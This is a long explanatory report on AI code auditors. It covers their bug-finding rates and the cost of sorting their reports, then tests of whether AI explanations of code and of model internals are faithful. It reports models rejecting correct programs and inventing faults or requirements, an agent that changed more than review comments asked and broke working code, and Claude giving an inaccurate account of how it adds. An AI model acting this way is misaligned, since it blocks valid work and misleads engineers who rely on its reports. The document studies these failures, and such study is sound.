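Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine unfamiliar bugs (56%) and ten of the other twelve (83%). Memory may account for some of this difference. But Opus 4.5, which recalled none of the bugs, also did better on those twelve, finding four of them and only one of the nine, so the twelve may simply be easier. The improvement from none to one to five on the unfamiliar bugs suggests that newer models are better at finding logic bugs, though with only nine bugs, each one found changes the result by 11 percentage points. The recall test is also imperfect, since seeing the code might remind a model of a bug it couldn't name otherwise.

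The same runs turned up 316 bugs outside the set of 21, all in old versions of the programs. If the auditor's reports had been scored only against the original 21, all 316 would have counted as false alarms.

The evidence for these extra bugs is weaker than for the original ones, because the researchers used a language model to verify them and remove duplicates. Anthropic says developers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, which is good evidence that those are real. Anthropic is reporting the other 127 to developers, and until they respond, the evidence for those bugs is mainly the model's judgement.

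In separate searches of current software, Anthropic's researchers found a flaw in Caliptra, a security component for chips, that could let it run unverified firmware, and a flaw in macOS that could give a local user full control of the computer. They also found more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether certain small programs can safely run inside the operating system, and several dozen in the compiler for the Rust programming language. One of the compiler bugs let it accept code that used memory the program had already freed, which Rust's rules are meant to prevent. Some of these programs are widely trusted to check other programs.

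### Recall on real pull requests

The logic bugs came from mature software libraries, whereas most AI auditors mainly review new changes. GitHub built a benchmark called ReviewBench from 219 proposed changes to open-source projects. With a budget of $3 per review, the best single-model setup caught 61.3% of the critical bugs, according to Help Net Security. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2%.

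The figure is much lower in the benchmark's public ranking. Foma (2026), an AI agent that writes a blog, retrieved the results on 11 October 2026 and found GitHub's own Copilot in first place among 28 entries. Its Balanced version had a recall of 26% and a precision of 87.8%. At those rates, Copilot would report 26 of every 100 confirmed issues, miss the other 74, and raise about four false alarms.

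The 61.3% covers only critical bugs, while the 26% covers all the issues in the benchmark that GitHub had confirmed as real. An auditor that concentrates on serious faults can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Companies often want that trade-off, but an engineer who hears that an auditor "catches 61%" could easily think it catches 61% of all faults.

From its own tests, GitHub estimates that Balanced catches 61% of issues and that 75% of its comments point to real ones. GitHub had updated the product since the October ranking, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier figures. The tests covered Balanced and the cheaper Lite version across 1.4 million pull requests, so any figure for the share of issues caught has to be an estimate.

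GitHub built the benchmark and sells the product at the top of the ranking, so none of these figures is independent. Foma's report covers only one point in time, and its author is unusual. Still, the 26% figure is hard to dismiss as advertising, because it makes the leading product look worse than GitHub's other figures do.

### Which faults auditors miss

AI auditors are most likely to find faults that are visible in a few lines of code. Vagabond Research found that models caught wrong logic, missing error handling and mismatched data types fairly reliably, but did much worse at working out what would happen once the code was in use. For example, in general reviews, four of the five models never caught a scheduled job that could run twice, and the fifth caught it 8% of the time. Cloudflare's difficulty with faults that depend on timing fits this pattern.

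Theori, a security company, reports something similar about code that AI agents write. It had five models from Anthropic and OpenAI build 28 apps, then scanned the apps with its own security-testing platform, according to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*. Theori has a commercial interest in showing that such apps need scanning.

The company had expected many injection flaws, which let an attacker disguise commands as ordinary input, but found few. The most common problem, at 21% of confirmed findings, was that an attacker or a burst of traffic could exhaust the app's resources. Some apps, for example, did not limit the number of requests or how much data one request could fetch. Theori's chief technology officer, Andrew Wesie, argues that models still struggle with these problems because they need to understand the limits of the whole system. The web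 shop's code may not show how many orders per second it should be able to handle, so an auditor that reads every line still cannot tell whether it handles enough.

Flaws that let users reach data beyond their permissions made up 11% of the findings in the small apps and 28% in a large content-management system that the models rewrote from old code. Each access check is easy to write, but the large system needs them in hundreds of places. If a model gets each check right 99% of the time, independently, an app with 300 such places has a 95% chance of at least one gap. An auditor has to notice where a check is missing, which may be in a file that the current pull request doesn't touch.

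Theori's scan shows what AI models got wrong when writing apps, which is only indirect evidence of what auditors miss. An auditor may share the difficulties of the model that wrote the app. But an automated scan found these faults, so a tool that looks specifically for missing permission checks could do much better than that model.

Checking the same code by another method can reveal what an AI auditor missed. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, tried to prove mathematically that parts of its code were correct. The company's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that one proof exposed a case, missed by an ordinary Claude review, in which the programming language does not define what the code will do. This is one company's account of a few bugs and can't establish how often AI reviews miss faults, but it confirms that a careful AI review can miss them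 in code its owners consider high-risk.

### Large searches of open-source software

AI auditors have reported many more faults in live searches. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a system called NOVA that read 3,915 open-source projects in two months. It reported 14,090 vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker could exploit), according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). Only 8% were of the kinds that fuzzers usually find. Many of the rest were access control flaws, especially in programs written in PHP, Java and Python, so AI auditors can evidently find such flaws, even if they miss some.

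Only 85 of NOVA's findings matched publicly recorded vulnerabilities, and most of those became public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them. This suggests that the system was not just repeating old reports. Calculating its recall on the published vulnerabilities would also require knowing how many it missed. Unit 42 has not named the affected projects or published identifiers for the flaws, so outsiders cannot check the total. The confirmation that each flaw is real came from NOVA's own validation process.

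Anthropic's search with Claude Mythos Preview has had more outside scrutiny, but TechTrenches' *AI Finds the Holes* describes the checked findings as high-severity. If so, their 90.8% precision is weak evidence of how accurate the less serious reports are.

Some evidence also comes from outside the companies that sell these auditors. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* counted the publicly recorded high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, a rise that coincided with the release of Mythos Preview. According to a ProPublica story on Techdirt's *bug hunting* page, a Microsoft manager told colleagues that the model lived up to Anthropic's claims. The model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in the company's SharePoint software in April.

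These counts make it very unlikely that most of the finds are imaginary. They also mean that people had missed many faults in heavily used software, so every older list of known faults is a poor basis for measuring recall. But we can't infer from the number of faults found how many remain. For example, Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those systems might now have almost no such issues, or they might still have thousands.

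Reports also count faults in different units. TechTrenches notes that Mozilla credited one model with finding 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150, but grouped them into 41 entries in its public advisory.

### What it costs to sort the reports

Theori's scans of the 28 apps produced 8,827 detections, or about 315 per app. The team merged duplicates and tried to build a working attack for each remaining detection, which left 434 confirmed findings, about 5% of the total. This percentage understates the scanner's precision, because many of the detections were duplicates, including some of real faults. The team may also have discarded real faults that it could not exploit. But a developer who received the raw output would have had to read about twenty detections for every confirmed fault.

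In a study by the security company Forescout, researchers examined 312 distinct candidate vulnerabilities in networking software and confirmed 99, just under a third. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and validation took about 80 more, or roughly 15 minutes per candidate.

By OpenAI's formula, a report is worth checking if fixing a real fault saves more than about 90 minutes, assuming that each check takes 15 minutes, each false alarm wastes another 20, and the success rate matches Forescout's. Fixing a serious security hole in networking software easily saves that much time, but fixing a minor fault in an internal tool may not, even though the auditor found it at almost no cost.

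Even when an AI auditor is accurate, a shortage of people can delay fixes. According to Help Net Security, maintainers of the open-source projects in Anthropic's search had received 1,596 reports and acknowledged 1,451 by 22 May 2026, but only 97 fixes had reached the projects. In an earlier project, Anthropic used an agent to find hundreds of potential bugs in popular Python packages, then carefully reviewed each one to avoid burdening maintainers with false reports. In Patch the Planet, a project by OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits, engineers also checked every finding before passing it on.

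A needless report can damage working code when an agent acts on it instead of a person. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a test of the company's own reviewer, Vet, on 15 programming tasks in which an agent's code already passed every test. Vet raised issues in eight tasks. Its comments called for more tests in six, and pointed to a real problem or a possible failure in an unusual case in the other two. Another agent then acted on the comments. Most of the code still worked, but in one task the agent changed more than the comments called for and broke the code.

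## Does an AI's explanation of a program say what the program does?

The summary "Orders of 100 euros or more ship free" was plausible but not faithful to the web shop's code. An engineer who reads an explanation instead of the code can usually judge only whether it is plausible, so researchers need other ways to check whether it is faithful.

Take a function that averages the most recent items in a list:

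```python
def mean_of_last(xs, n):
    return sum(xs[-n:]) / n
```

The expression `xs[-n:]` selects the last n items of the list `xs`. The function adds them up and divides by n, so for the list [2, 4, 6, 8] and n = 2 it returns 7.0, the mean of 6 and 8. The description "Returns the mean of the last n items" is true for every list with at least n items. If the list is shorter, the expression selects the whole list, but the function still divides by n. For [4, 8] and n = 3, it divides 12 by 3 and returns 4.0, although the mean of the two items is 6.0.

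A faithful explanation would be "Adds up the last n items, or the whole list if it is shorter, and divides by n." It doesn't include a judgement about whether this behaviour is a fault, because that can't be determined from the code alone. If a shop that opened two days ago wants its average sales over three days, with the day before opening counted as zero, 4.0 is right. But a teacher averaging a pupil's last three marks, when the pupil has only two, wants 6.0.

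### What the code does and why someone wrote it that way

"It divides by n so that missing days count as zero" gives a reason for the way the code was written. Anyone can run the program and confirm that it returns 4.0, but the result doesn't show why the programmer divided by n. The programmer may never have thought about lists with fewer than n entries.

Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, gave students separate explanations of what a program does, why its mechanism works and what it is trying to accomplish. The code determines what the program does and how its mechanism works, but establishing its purpose requires other evidence. Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, give the example of a single line that sorts a list of words. The line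 is correct only if the programmer wanted capital letters to affect the order, which can't be determined from the line itself.

*Uncovering Code Insights* (2025) describes a system that looks for this evidence in a project's GitHub records. Simply asking a model whether an explanation was acceptable gave inconsistent results, so the system has the model list each factual claim in the explanation and check it against the code and the records. If the model that wrote the code left no record of its reasons, they may be recoverable only from its weights, if at all, and explaining weights is a separate problem.

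### Three tests of an explanation

One test is to have a person or a model predict the program's outputs for certain inputs from the explanation alone, then run the program to compare. Given "Returns the mean of the last n items", a reader would answer 6.0 for [4, 8] and n = 3, or object that the explanation doesn't cover the case. If the program doesn't return 6.0, the explanation is either false or incomplete. The choice of inputs matters a great deal, because the same explanation passes on [2, 4, 6, 8] and n = 2.

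Another test is to change the program's behaviour and see whether the explanation changes too. Suppose we replace `/ n` with `/ len(xs[-n:])`, which divides by the number of items actually present. The function now returns 6.0 for [4, 8] and n = 3. A model that writes "Returns the mean of the last n items" for both versions has missed the difference.

We can also change only the names and comments. If we rename the function `largest_of_last`, it still returns 7.0 for [2, 4, 6, 8] and n = 2, so a description of its behaviour should stay the same apart from the new name. If the model writes that the function returns the largest of the last n items, it has relied on the name rather than the code. A description of the function's purpose may reasonably change, since a name is some evidence of what the programmer wanted.

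An explanation needs to pass all three tests. "Performs a calculation on a list" is so vague that it holds however the names in the code are changed, but nobody could predict an output from it. A word-for-word paraphrase of the code passes all three but saves the reader very little work.

Software can directly check some of a model's claims about a program. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) compares such claims with the results of static analysis, which examines code without running it. This check passes some misleading claims and rejects some sound ones, and it has the same theoretical limits as any other procedure for judging programs.

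### When the code changes and the explanation does not

*Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues, 2026) applied the behaviour-changing test to two generations of OpenAI models. The researchers asked a model to explain a program in plain English, made one small change to the program, and asked again in a new conversation. People then compared the two explanations, and the model succeeded only if they could tell from the explanations what had changed.

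GPT-4's success rate on 12 programs that the researchers had built with its help fell from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for programs that run parallel threads. GPT-4 succeeded on 49.3% of 150 changes to 50 human-written programs, and the much newer GPT-5.2 succeeded on 85.3%.

One change was to a function named `get_min`, which returned the first item in a heap, a data structure that keeps its smallest item at the front. The researchers made it return the last item instead, but GPT-4 explained both versions as returning the smallest item. In another case, the researchers altered a well-known sorting method to split the list at one third of its length instead of in the middle. This time GPT-4 described the change and called it a mistake.

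Some of the failures are omissions. The researchers removed a value that one helper function should have returned, and neither of GPT-4's explanations was detailed enough to include it. An engineer relying on either would have missed the fault, so for an audit the omission is nearly as bad as a false statement.

GPT-5.2's result is a large improvement, but its explanations still did not recognisably reflect 22 of the 150 changes. The programs were short, and each change was made deliberately to alter the program's behaviour. Newer models probably miss fewer changes, but the GPT-5.2 figures don't show whether newer models do as well on large programs with many threads, where GPT-4 did worst.

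### When only the names change

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, changed the names in each program without changing its behaviour. They used neutral placeholders such as `var0` in one condition and names from an unrelated program in another. The model then had to choose between a description of the program it was shown and a description of the program that had supplied the misleading names. Guessing would be right half the time.

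| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models chose the right description almost as often when the names were neutral, so they could evidently recognise it from the code. With misleading names, the same models chose the wrong description in more than a fifth of cases, although the code still contained everything they had used before. Shen and colleagues also tried different instructions and additional training, but neither removed the sensitivity to names.

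Names mattered less in a further test, in which the models had to name the type of one variable, such as number or text, when the surrounding lines already determined the answer. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by about three percentage points at most, and the differences were not statistically significant. Misleading names seem to do the most harm when a model has to summarize a whole piece of code, which is what an engineer usually wants from an explanation.

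Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, found that removing informative names lowered the score for GPT-4o's summaries of larger pieces of code from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. GPT-4o recognised one program as the game Minesweeper when it had its original names, but described it line by line when they were removed. The lower score is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it looks, because the scoring rewarded summaries for capturing the program's intention, and a line-by-line account could lose points while being true to the code.

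Le and colleagues also ran a version of the output test, and its results are harder to dismiss because a program's output does not depend on what its variables are called. When the names were changed, the share of correct predictions at the first attempt fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on one benchmark and from 85.4% to 71.2% on another. They suspect that familiar names help a model recall similar programs from its training. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) adds that misleading names increase the errors that models make with high confidence, so a confident tone is weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

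The models in these experiments are old, and few programmers deliberately name a function after an unrelated one. But when a function is named for what it should do, any bug makes the name slightly misleading. `mean_of_last`, for example, sometimes returns something that isn't the mean.

### Explanations of repairs

An auditor often has to explain what is wrong with a program as well as what it does. Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,756 explanations from three systems that use language models to repair code for *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*. Two experienced annotators compared each explanation with the faulty program and the developer's own fix, and a third helped settle disagreements. They judged 69.3% of the explanations incorrect. The rate was 57.1% for a system using GPT-4o, and 70.7% and 87.5% for two systems using the smaller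 CodeLlama 13B.

In one case, a function returned stored text without checking whether the text existed. One repair system wrongly explained that the mistake was returning the text at all. Its repair passed all the available tests but did not fix the fault. An engineer who understood the code could have learned more from the bad explanation than from the test results.

Nguyen Tung and colleagues also used the behaviour-changing and behaviour-preserving tests to build MetaReJ, an automatic detector of incorrect explanations. MetaReJ makes several versions of the faulty program, only some of which behave the same as the original. The model explains how to fix each version, then judges whether that explanation also applies to the original program. The model should accept the explanations for versions that behave the same and reject the others. If its answers break this pattern too often, MetaReJ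 marks the original explanation as incorrect.

On average, 92% of the explanations that MetaReJ marked as incorrect were incorrect, and it caught 64% of all the incorrect ones. The 92% is less striking because 69% of all the explanations were incorrect. If a model makes the same mistake about every version, its answers are consistent and MetaReJ misses the mistake. More testing of the same kind won't fix this.

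### Verdicts, explanations and fixes

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested whether models judge code more carefully when they have to explain their judgement. They used more than 700 short programming tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs benchmarks. Each task came with a written requirement, a correct program and a faulty one. The models read the requirement and one of the programs, and decided whether the program met the requirement. They could not run any code.

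The researchers used three kinds of prompt. The simplest asked only for a yes or a no. A longer one also asked for a brief explanation. The longest asked for a verdict and, if the verdict was no, for an explanation and a corrected program. This is how often each model rejected the correct programs in HumanEval:

| Model | Verdict only | With an explanation | With an explanation and a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
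| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs with the simplest prompt, and more with the longest. GPT-4o's rejection rate rose most, and on MBPP it went from 35.9% to 87.9%. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, and made Gemini and Mistral slightly less likely to reject correct HumanEval programs.

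The longer prompts did reduce the opposite error, accepting faulty programs. GPT-4o accepted four faulty HumanEval programs with the simplest prompt and none with the longest. But it also rejected 120 correct programs instead of 43, or about 19 more false rejections for each additional faulty program caught. Half of the programs in this test were faulty. If only one in ten were, and the error rates stayed the same, about 87% of GPT-4o's rejections with the longest prompt would be wrong.

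Both of the longer prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation. A model writes its answer in order, so the written explanation could not have informed the verdict. The request for an explanation and a fix must have changed the verdict, perhaps because it suggested there was something to fix. Jin and Chen also warn that a longer prompt may imply a stricter standard.

The explanations for these false rejections described faults that did not exist. In 48.2% of cases, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would demonstrate it. In another 14.1%, it invented a requirement. Mistaken claims about boundary values made up 13.2%, and misreadings of the requirement 11.7%. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so an engineer would have to check the code before dismissing most of these explanations.

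### Two measures of the explanation

Jin and Chen then examined the explanations themselves. They counted an explanation as consistent if it supported the model's own verdict, even if the verdict was wrong. GPT-4o's explanations were contradictory or unclear in 24 cases when it only had to explain, and in 39 when it also had to propose a fix. Gemini's count fell from 185 to 128, so asking for a fix does not always make explanations less consistent.

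In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, the verdict rejected a program that the explanation described as fine, while in 88% of Gemini's, the verdict accepted a program that the explanation described as defective. Gemini's kind is more dangerous in an automatic pipeline, because a script that reads only the verdict will merge the code, whereas a person who reads the explanation might notice the problem.

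Fault-awareness measures whether an explanation matches the actual fault. Jin and Chen applied this measure to faulty programs that the models had correctly rejected. GPT-4o's explanations matched the symptom in 94.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the benchmark, but matched the type of fault in only 58.3% to 70.8%. Claude's explanations matched the type in 57.9% to 75.2% of cases, and Llama's in 41.7% to 52.2%.

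The near-perfect symptom scores are easy to achieve because the categories are broad, such as wrong output, a crash or a program that never finishes, and most faults in short functions produce wrong output. An explanation can therefore match the symptom without identifying the cause.

The lower scores for fault type may be too harsh. One program counted the digits of a number but stopped when the remaining number was 12 instead of 0. The model's explanation identified the faulty condition and included the correction, which was to continue the loop to 0. A programmer could have fixed the fault from that explanation, but it counted as a mismatch because it described the fault as missing logic and the benchmark labelled it a wrong value. GPT-4o assigned the scores for both measures, and some of the explanations it graded were its own.

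Neither measure shows that an explanation is faithful. A consistent explanation can support a wrong verdict, and models sometimes state the relevant rule correctly but still approve code they wrote that breaks it.

Running the proposed fixes was more useful than reading the explanations. Jin and Chen built a filter that overturns a rejection if the original program passes the tests and the fix either behaves identically or breaks something. On average across the five models, it cut the rejection rate for correct programs from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. It also let through a few more faulty programs, because tests miss some faults. The tasks are small and the models are no longer the best available, so these rates are a poor guide to how a current auditor with access to a whole code base would perform. Companies should test how much the wording of the request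 affects the results in their own systems.

### When an explanation becomes a comment

Engineers often keep a model's explanation in the program as a comment, and other models may later rely on it. Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi tested how such comments affect automated bug fixing. They used GPT-3.5 to write comments for Java functions and gave the commented functions to models trained to fix bugs. They counted a fix as correct only if it exactly matched the developer's.

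Comments written from the corrected function helped a lot. They raised the share of correct repairs from 2.78% to 9.80% for the model CodeT5+, trained with comments. In practice, such comments aren't available, because nobody has the corrected function before the repair. They can also give away part of the answer.

Comments written from the faulty function did not help. The rate of correct repairs fell from 2.78% to 2.67% for CodeT5+ trained with comments, and from 3.26% to 2.92% for the version trained without them. Vitale and colleagues conclude that such comments can mislead repair models. The drops were small, about 13 and 40 fewer correct repairs out of 11,637. The larger loss was the missed improvement, since a comment stating the real requirement could have helped.

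In one example, a comment mentioned that a function catches errors and records them in an event, and the model produced a wrong fix. When the researchers deleted that part of the comment, the model fixed the function correctly.

An auditor's accurate description of faulty code can mislead later models if it becomes documentation. "Divides by n even if the list is shorter" accurately describes `mean_of_last`, but a model that reads it as a comment in the code may take it as a requirement and preserve the fault. "Returns the mean of the last n items" is an inaccurate description of the program, but it would help a model repair the fault. A comment should therefore make clear whether it describes what the code does now or what it was intended to do, though a model that has only the code may not know what was intended.

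### Why explanations drift towards the intention

Most published code does roughly what its names and comments suggest, so a model that learns from this code can often predict a correct description from the name alone. Shen and colleagues note that using such clues is usually beneficial. Similarly, a program that looks like a familiar method, such as a standard sorting method, usually is one, so the standard description is usually right. The standard description fails when someone has altered a detail, as in Khatib and colleagues' experiment.

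An auditor has further clues to what the code is meant to do, because it reads the description of the change and perhaps the original request. It needs these to recognise a fault, but it can also reuse them as its explanation of the code. If the author model describes its change as "adds a function that returns the mean of the last n items", the auditor can paraphrase this and sound entirely convincing.

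Training may not correct the habit, because a rater who reads an explanation without running the code can reward it for being clear and plausible, but not for being true. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) gives an extreme example from very small models, about the size of GPT-2. Their explanations were fluent but described a different algorithm from the one in the code, and their training had never rewarded the generated text for matching the program. Today's models are far better, so the example shows how the problem can arise, not how large it is now.

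People have similar difficulties. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners tried to work out the output of AI-written programs, half of which were faulty. They did significantly better on the correct programs. Faulty code may be harder to follow, but students who understood the task may also have given the output the program was meant to produce instead of its actual output.

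Models also make errors in the other direction. Jin and Chen's models often invented faults in correct code, especially when the prompt asked for a fix. A model probably tends to find faults when it is told to correct a program, and to describe what the program is for when it is asked to explain it, as when an engineer asks what new code does.

In an audit, an explanation does the most damage when it wrongly describes what the code was meant to do instead of what it does. If an explanation of `mean_of_last` said that it returns the largest item, the engineer would notice the conflict with the specification and check the code. But the incorrect explanation "Returns the mean of the last n items" matches the specification, so the engineer has no reason to check.

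Suppose a company has 1,000 functions, ten of them faulty. A model that always describes what a function is meant to do is right about the other 990, so it is 99% accurate, but its explanations reveal none of the faults. A second model correctly describes the behaviour of 95% of functions, faulty or not. Its mistakes would lead engineers to check about 50 correct functions unnecessarily, but its explanations would reveal nine or ten of the faults on average. A test that measured only the share of correct explanations would rank the first model higher.

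## Can an AI explain the part of another AI that was learned and not written?

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. An auditor could have read every line of the program that ran the model without finding the reason, because no line contained an instruction to switch languages. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports a likely cause in the training data, where some examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language. The model had apparently learned to infer a user's native language from faint clues, a habit stored in its weights.

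Auditing the source code of an AI system is still useful because it can show which text the model learned from, how the training program scored its answers and which tools the finished model can use. An auditor who checked the data might have noticed the mismatched pairs, but would have had to guess what the model would learn from them.

An engineer who doubts an explanation of `mean_of_last` can check it by reading the function's two lines. Nobody can read weights this way, because they are numbers without names or comments. Researchers can instead test an explanation of weights by using it to predict something they can measure, or by changing something inside the model and seeing whether the explanation let them predict the effect.

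### Explaining one neuron at a time

A language model does much of its arithmetic in small units called neurons. Each neuron uses some of the weights to combine the numbers it receives, then passes on a single number, its activation. A neuron with a high activation on "Wednesday" and almost none on most other words may be related to days of the week.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. For each neuron, the method works like this:

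1. Run GPT-2 on a large amount of text and collect excerpts that strongly activate the neuron.
2. Show GPT-4 these excerpts with the activation on each word, and ask for a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
3. Give GPT-4 the explanation and some text, without the activations, and have it predict the activation on each word.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations. The score is their correlation, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

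This resembles the test in which someone predicts a program's outputs from an explanation alone. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, though those for more than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8.

Even a high-scoring explanation covers only the text that activates a neuron, not what the neuron does next. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or counting sentences.

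### A stricter test of the best explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing examples that fitted each explanation and checked whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for anything else that activated the neuron.

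On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the examples that matched their explanations (the precision), and the explanations covered 50% of what the neurons responded to (the recall). One neuron, whose explanation was "days of the week", responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday" in one of the test sentences. It also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this top group, explanations with higher scores from GPT-4 did not have better results.

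Huang and colleagues show how a half-wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten excerpts, five that strongly activate the neuron and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", so the explanation predicts them correctly. The mistake shows up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one in a thousand excerpts does, the chance that at least one of the five will is about 0.5%.

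Huang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-2 used the neurons for the concepts named in the neurons' explanations. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers made such swaps in tasks on numbers, verb tenses and capital cities.

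On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, though neurons related to numbers were the exception. Choosing neurons by how closely their measured activations followed the concept worked far better, so GPT-2 did have neurons with the right effects, but the explanations mostly failed to identify them. Even then, changing the model's behaviour took hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which a single neuron was enough. This suggests that part of the problem was explaining neurons one at a time.

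### From neurons to features

Many researchers now explain features instead of individual neurons. A feature is a pattern across many neurons that often corresponds to a recognisable concept. Researchers find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by combining a few patterns from a large dictionary. The training doesn't require these patterns to make sense to people, so a person or a model has to label them afterwards, often using the method OpenAI used for neurons.

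These automatic labels are still unreliable. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used existing labels for features of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Activations predicted from the labels had an average correlation of only 0.43 with the real ones.

The researchers also trained models to write new labels and examined 100 that got the lowest possible score because they disagreed with the existing ones. They judged the existing label to be at fault in about 44% of cases and the new one in just over a quarter. One feature, for example, activated on phrases such as "rather than". The existing label described it as technical terms related to computation, while the new one correctly described it as phrases of comparison or contrast. The sample contained only severe disagreements, so 44% is not the overall error rate of the existing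 labels. Still, a test that uses model-written labels as its answer key can mark a correct explanation wrong.

### Asking a model about itself

Asking a model to explain its own weights can produce a false answer. Anthropic's researchers found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model investigated in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic's Claude Thinks*, Claude describes addition as the carrying method taught in school. For 47 + 38, that means adding 7 and 8, writing down 5, and carrying 1 to the tens. Internally, Claude instead used several approximate calculations in parallel.

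Both methods give 85, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The schoolbook account would do poorly on this test, but only because it wouldn't improve predictions. Anyone who expects Claude to add correctly will predict the right sum without it. The account might lead to a wrong prediction when Claude makes a mistake, because approximating may cause errors on different sums than missing a carry would.

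Researchers can learn more about the mechanism by changing a model's internal features and seeing how its answer changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts how Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected if the feature represented the state. This is strong evidence for the explanation, but getting it takes a lot of human work for each question. The features also came from a more readable model trained to imitate Claude, and that model may work differently inside.

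ByteByteGo concludes that the part of a model that writes explanations can't access the model's strategies. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is too strong as a general rule, because training can greatly improve a model's reports about itself.

### Does a model explain itself better than another model does?

Li and colleagues ran experiments on one model, the target, then trained explainer models to predict the results. They compared an explainer that started as a copy of the target with explainers that started as other models.

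In one task, the target received an unfinished sentence such as "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replaced part of its internal state with the state produced by "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, to what. In another, the target answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to predict how removing the hint would affect the answer.

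The target in both tasks was Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. These are the shares of predictions that were right in full:

| Explainer | Replaced internal state | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made a larger difference than which model did the explaining. Without training, Qwen said that the hint had affected its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint affected about half of its answers. After the same training, Qwen explained itself better than Llama explained Qwen.

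A further test is evidence against the explanation that Llama is just worse at the task. The researchers trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.1 at best and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

However, the explaining model did not have to be the target itself. Llama-3-8B, the target's predecessor, scored 77.0, and a version of the target trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its instruction-following version scored 57.1, while Gemma itself scored 43.5. The advantage seems to come from having internal activations similar to the target's, which closely related models also have.

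Even when a model in these experiments explained "itself", the explainer and the target were closely related but not identical, because training changed the explainer's weights while the target stayed fixed. The results therefore don't show that a model in normal use can report accurately on itself. The models were also small, and the questions were ones that an experiment could answer. The experiments did not cover the harder task of describing a whole method of calculation, as in the addition case.

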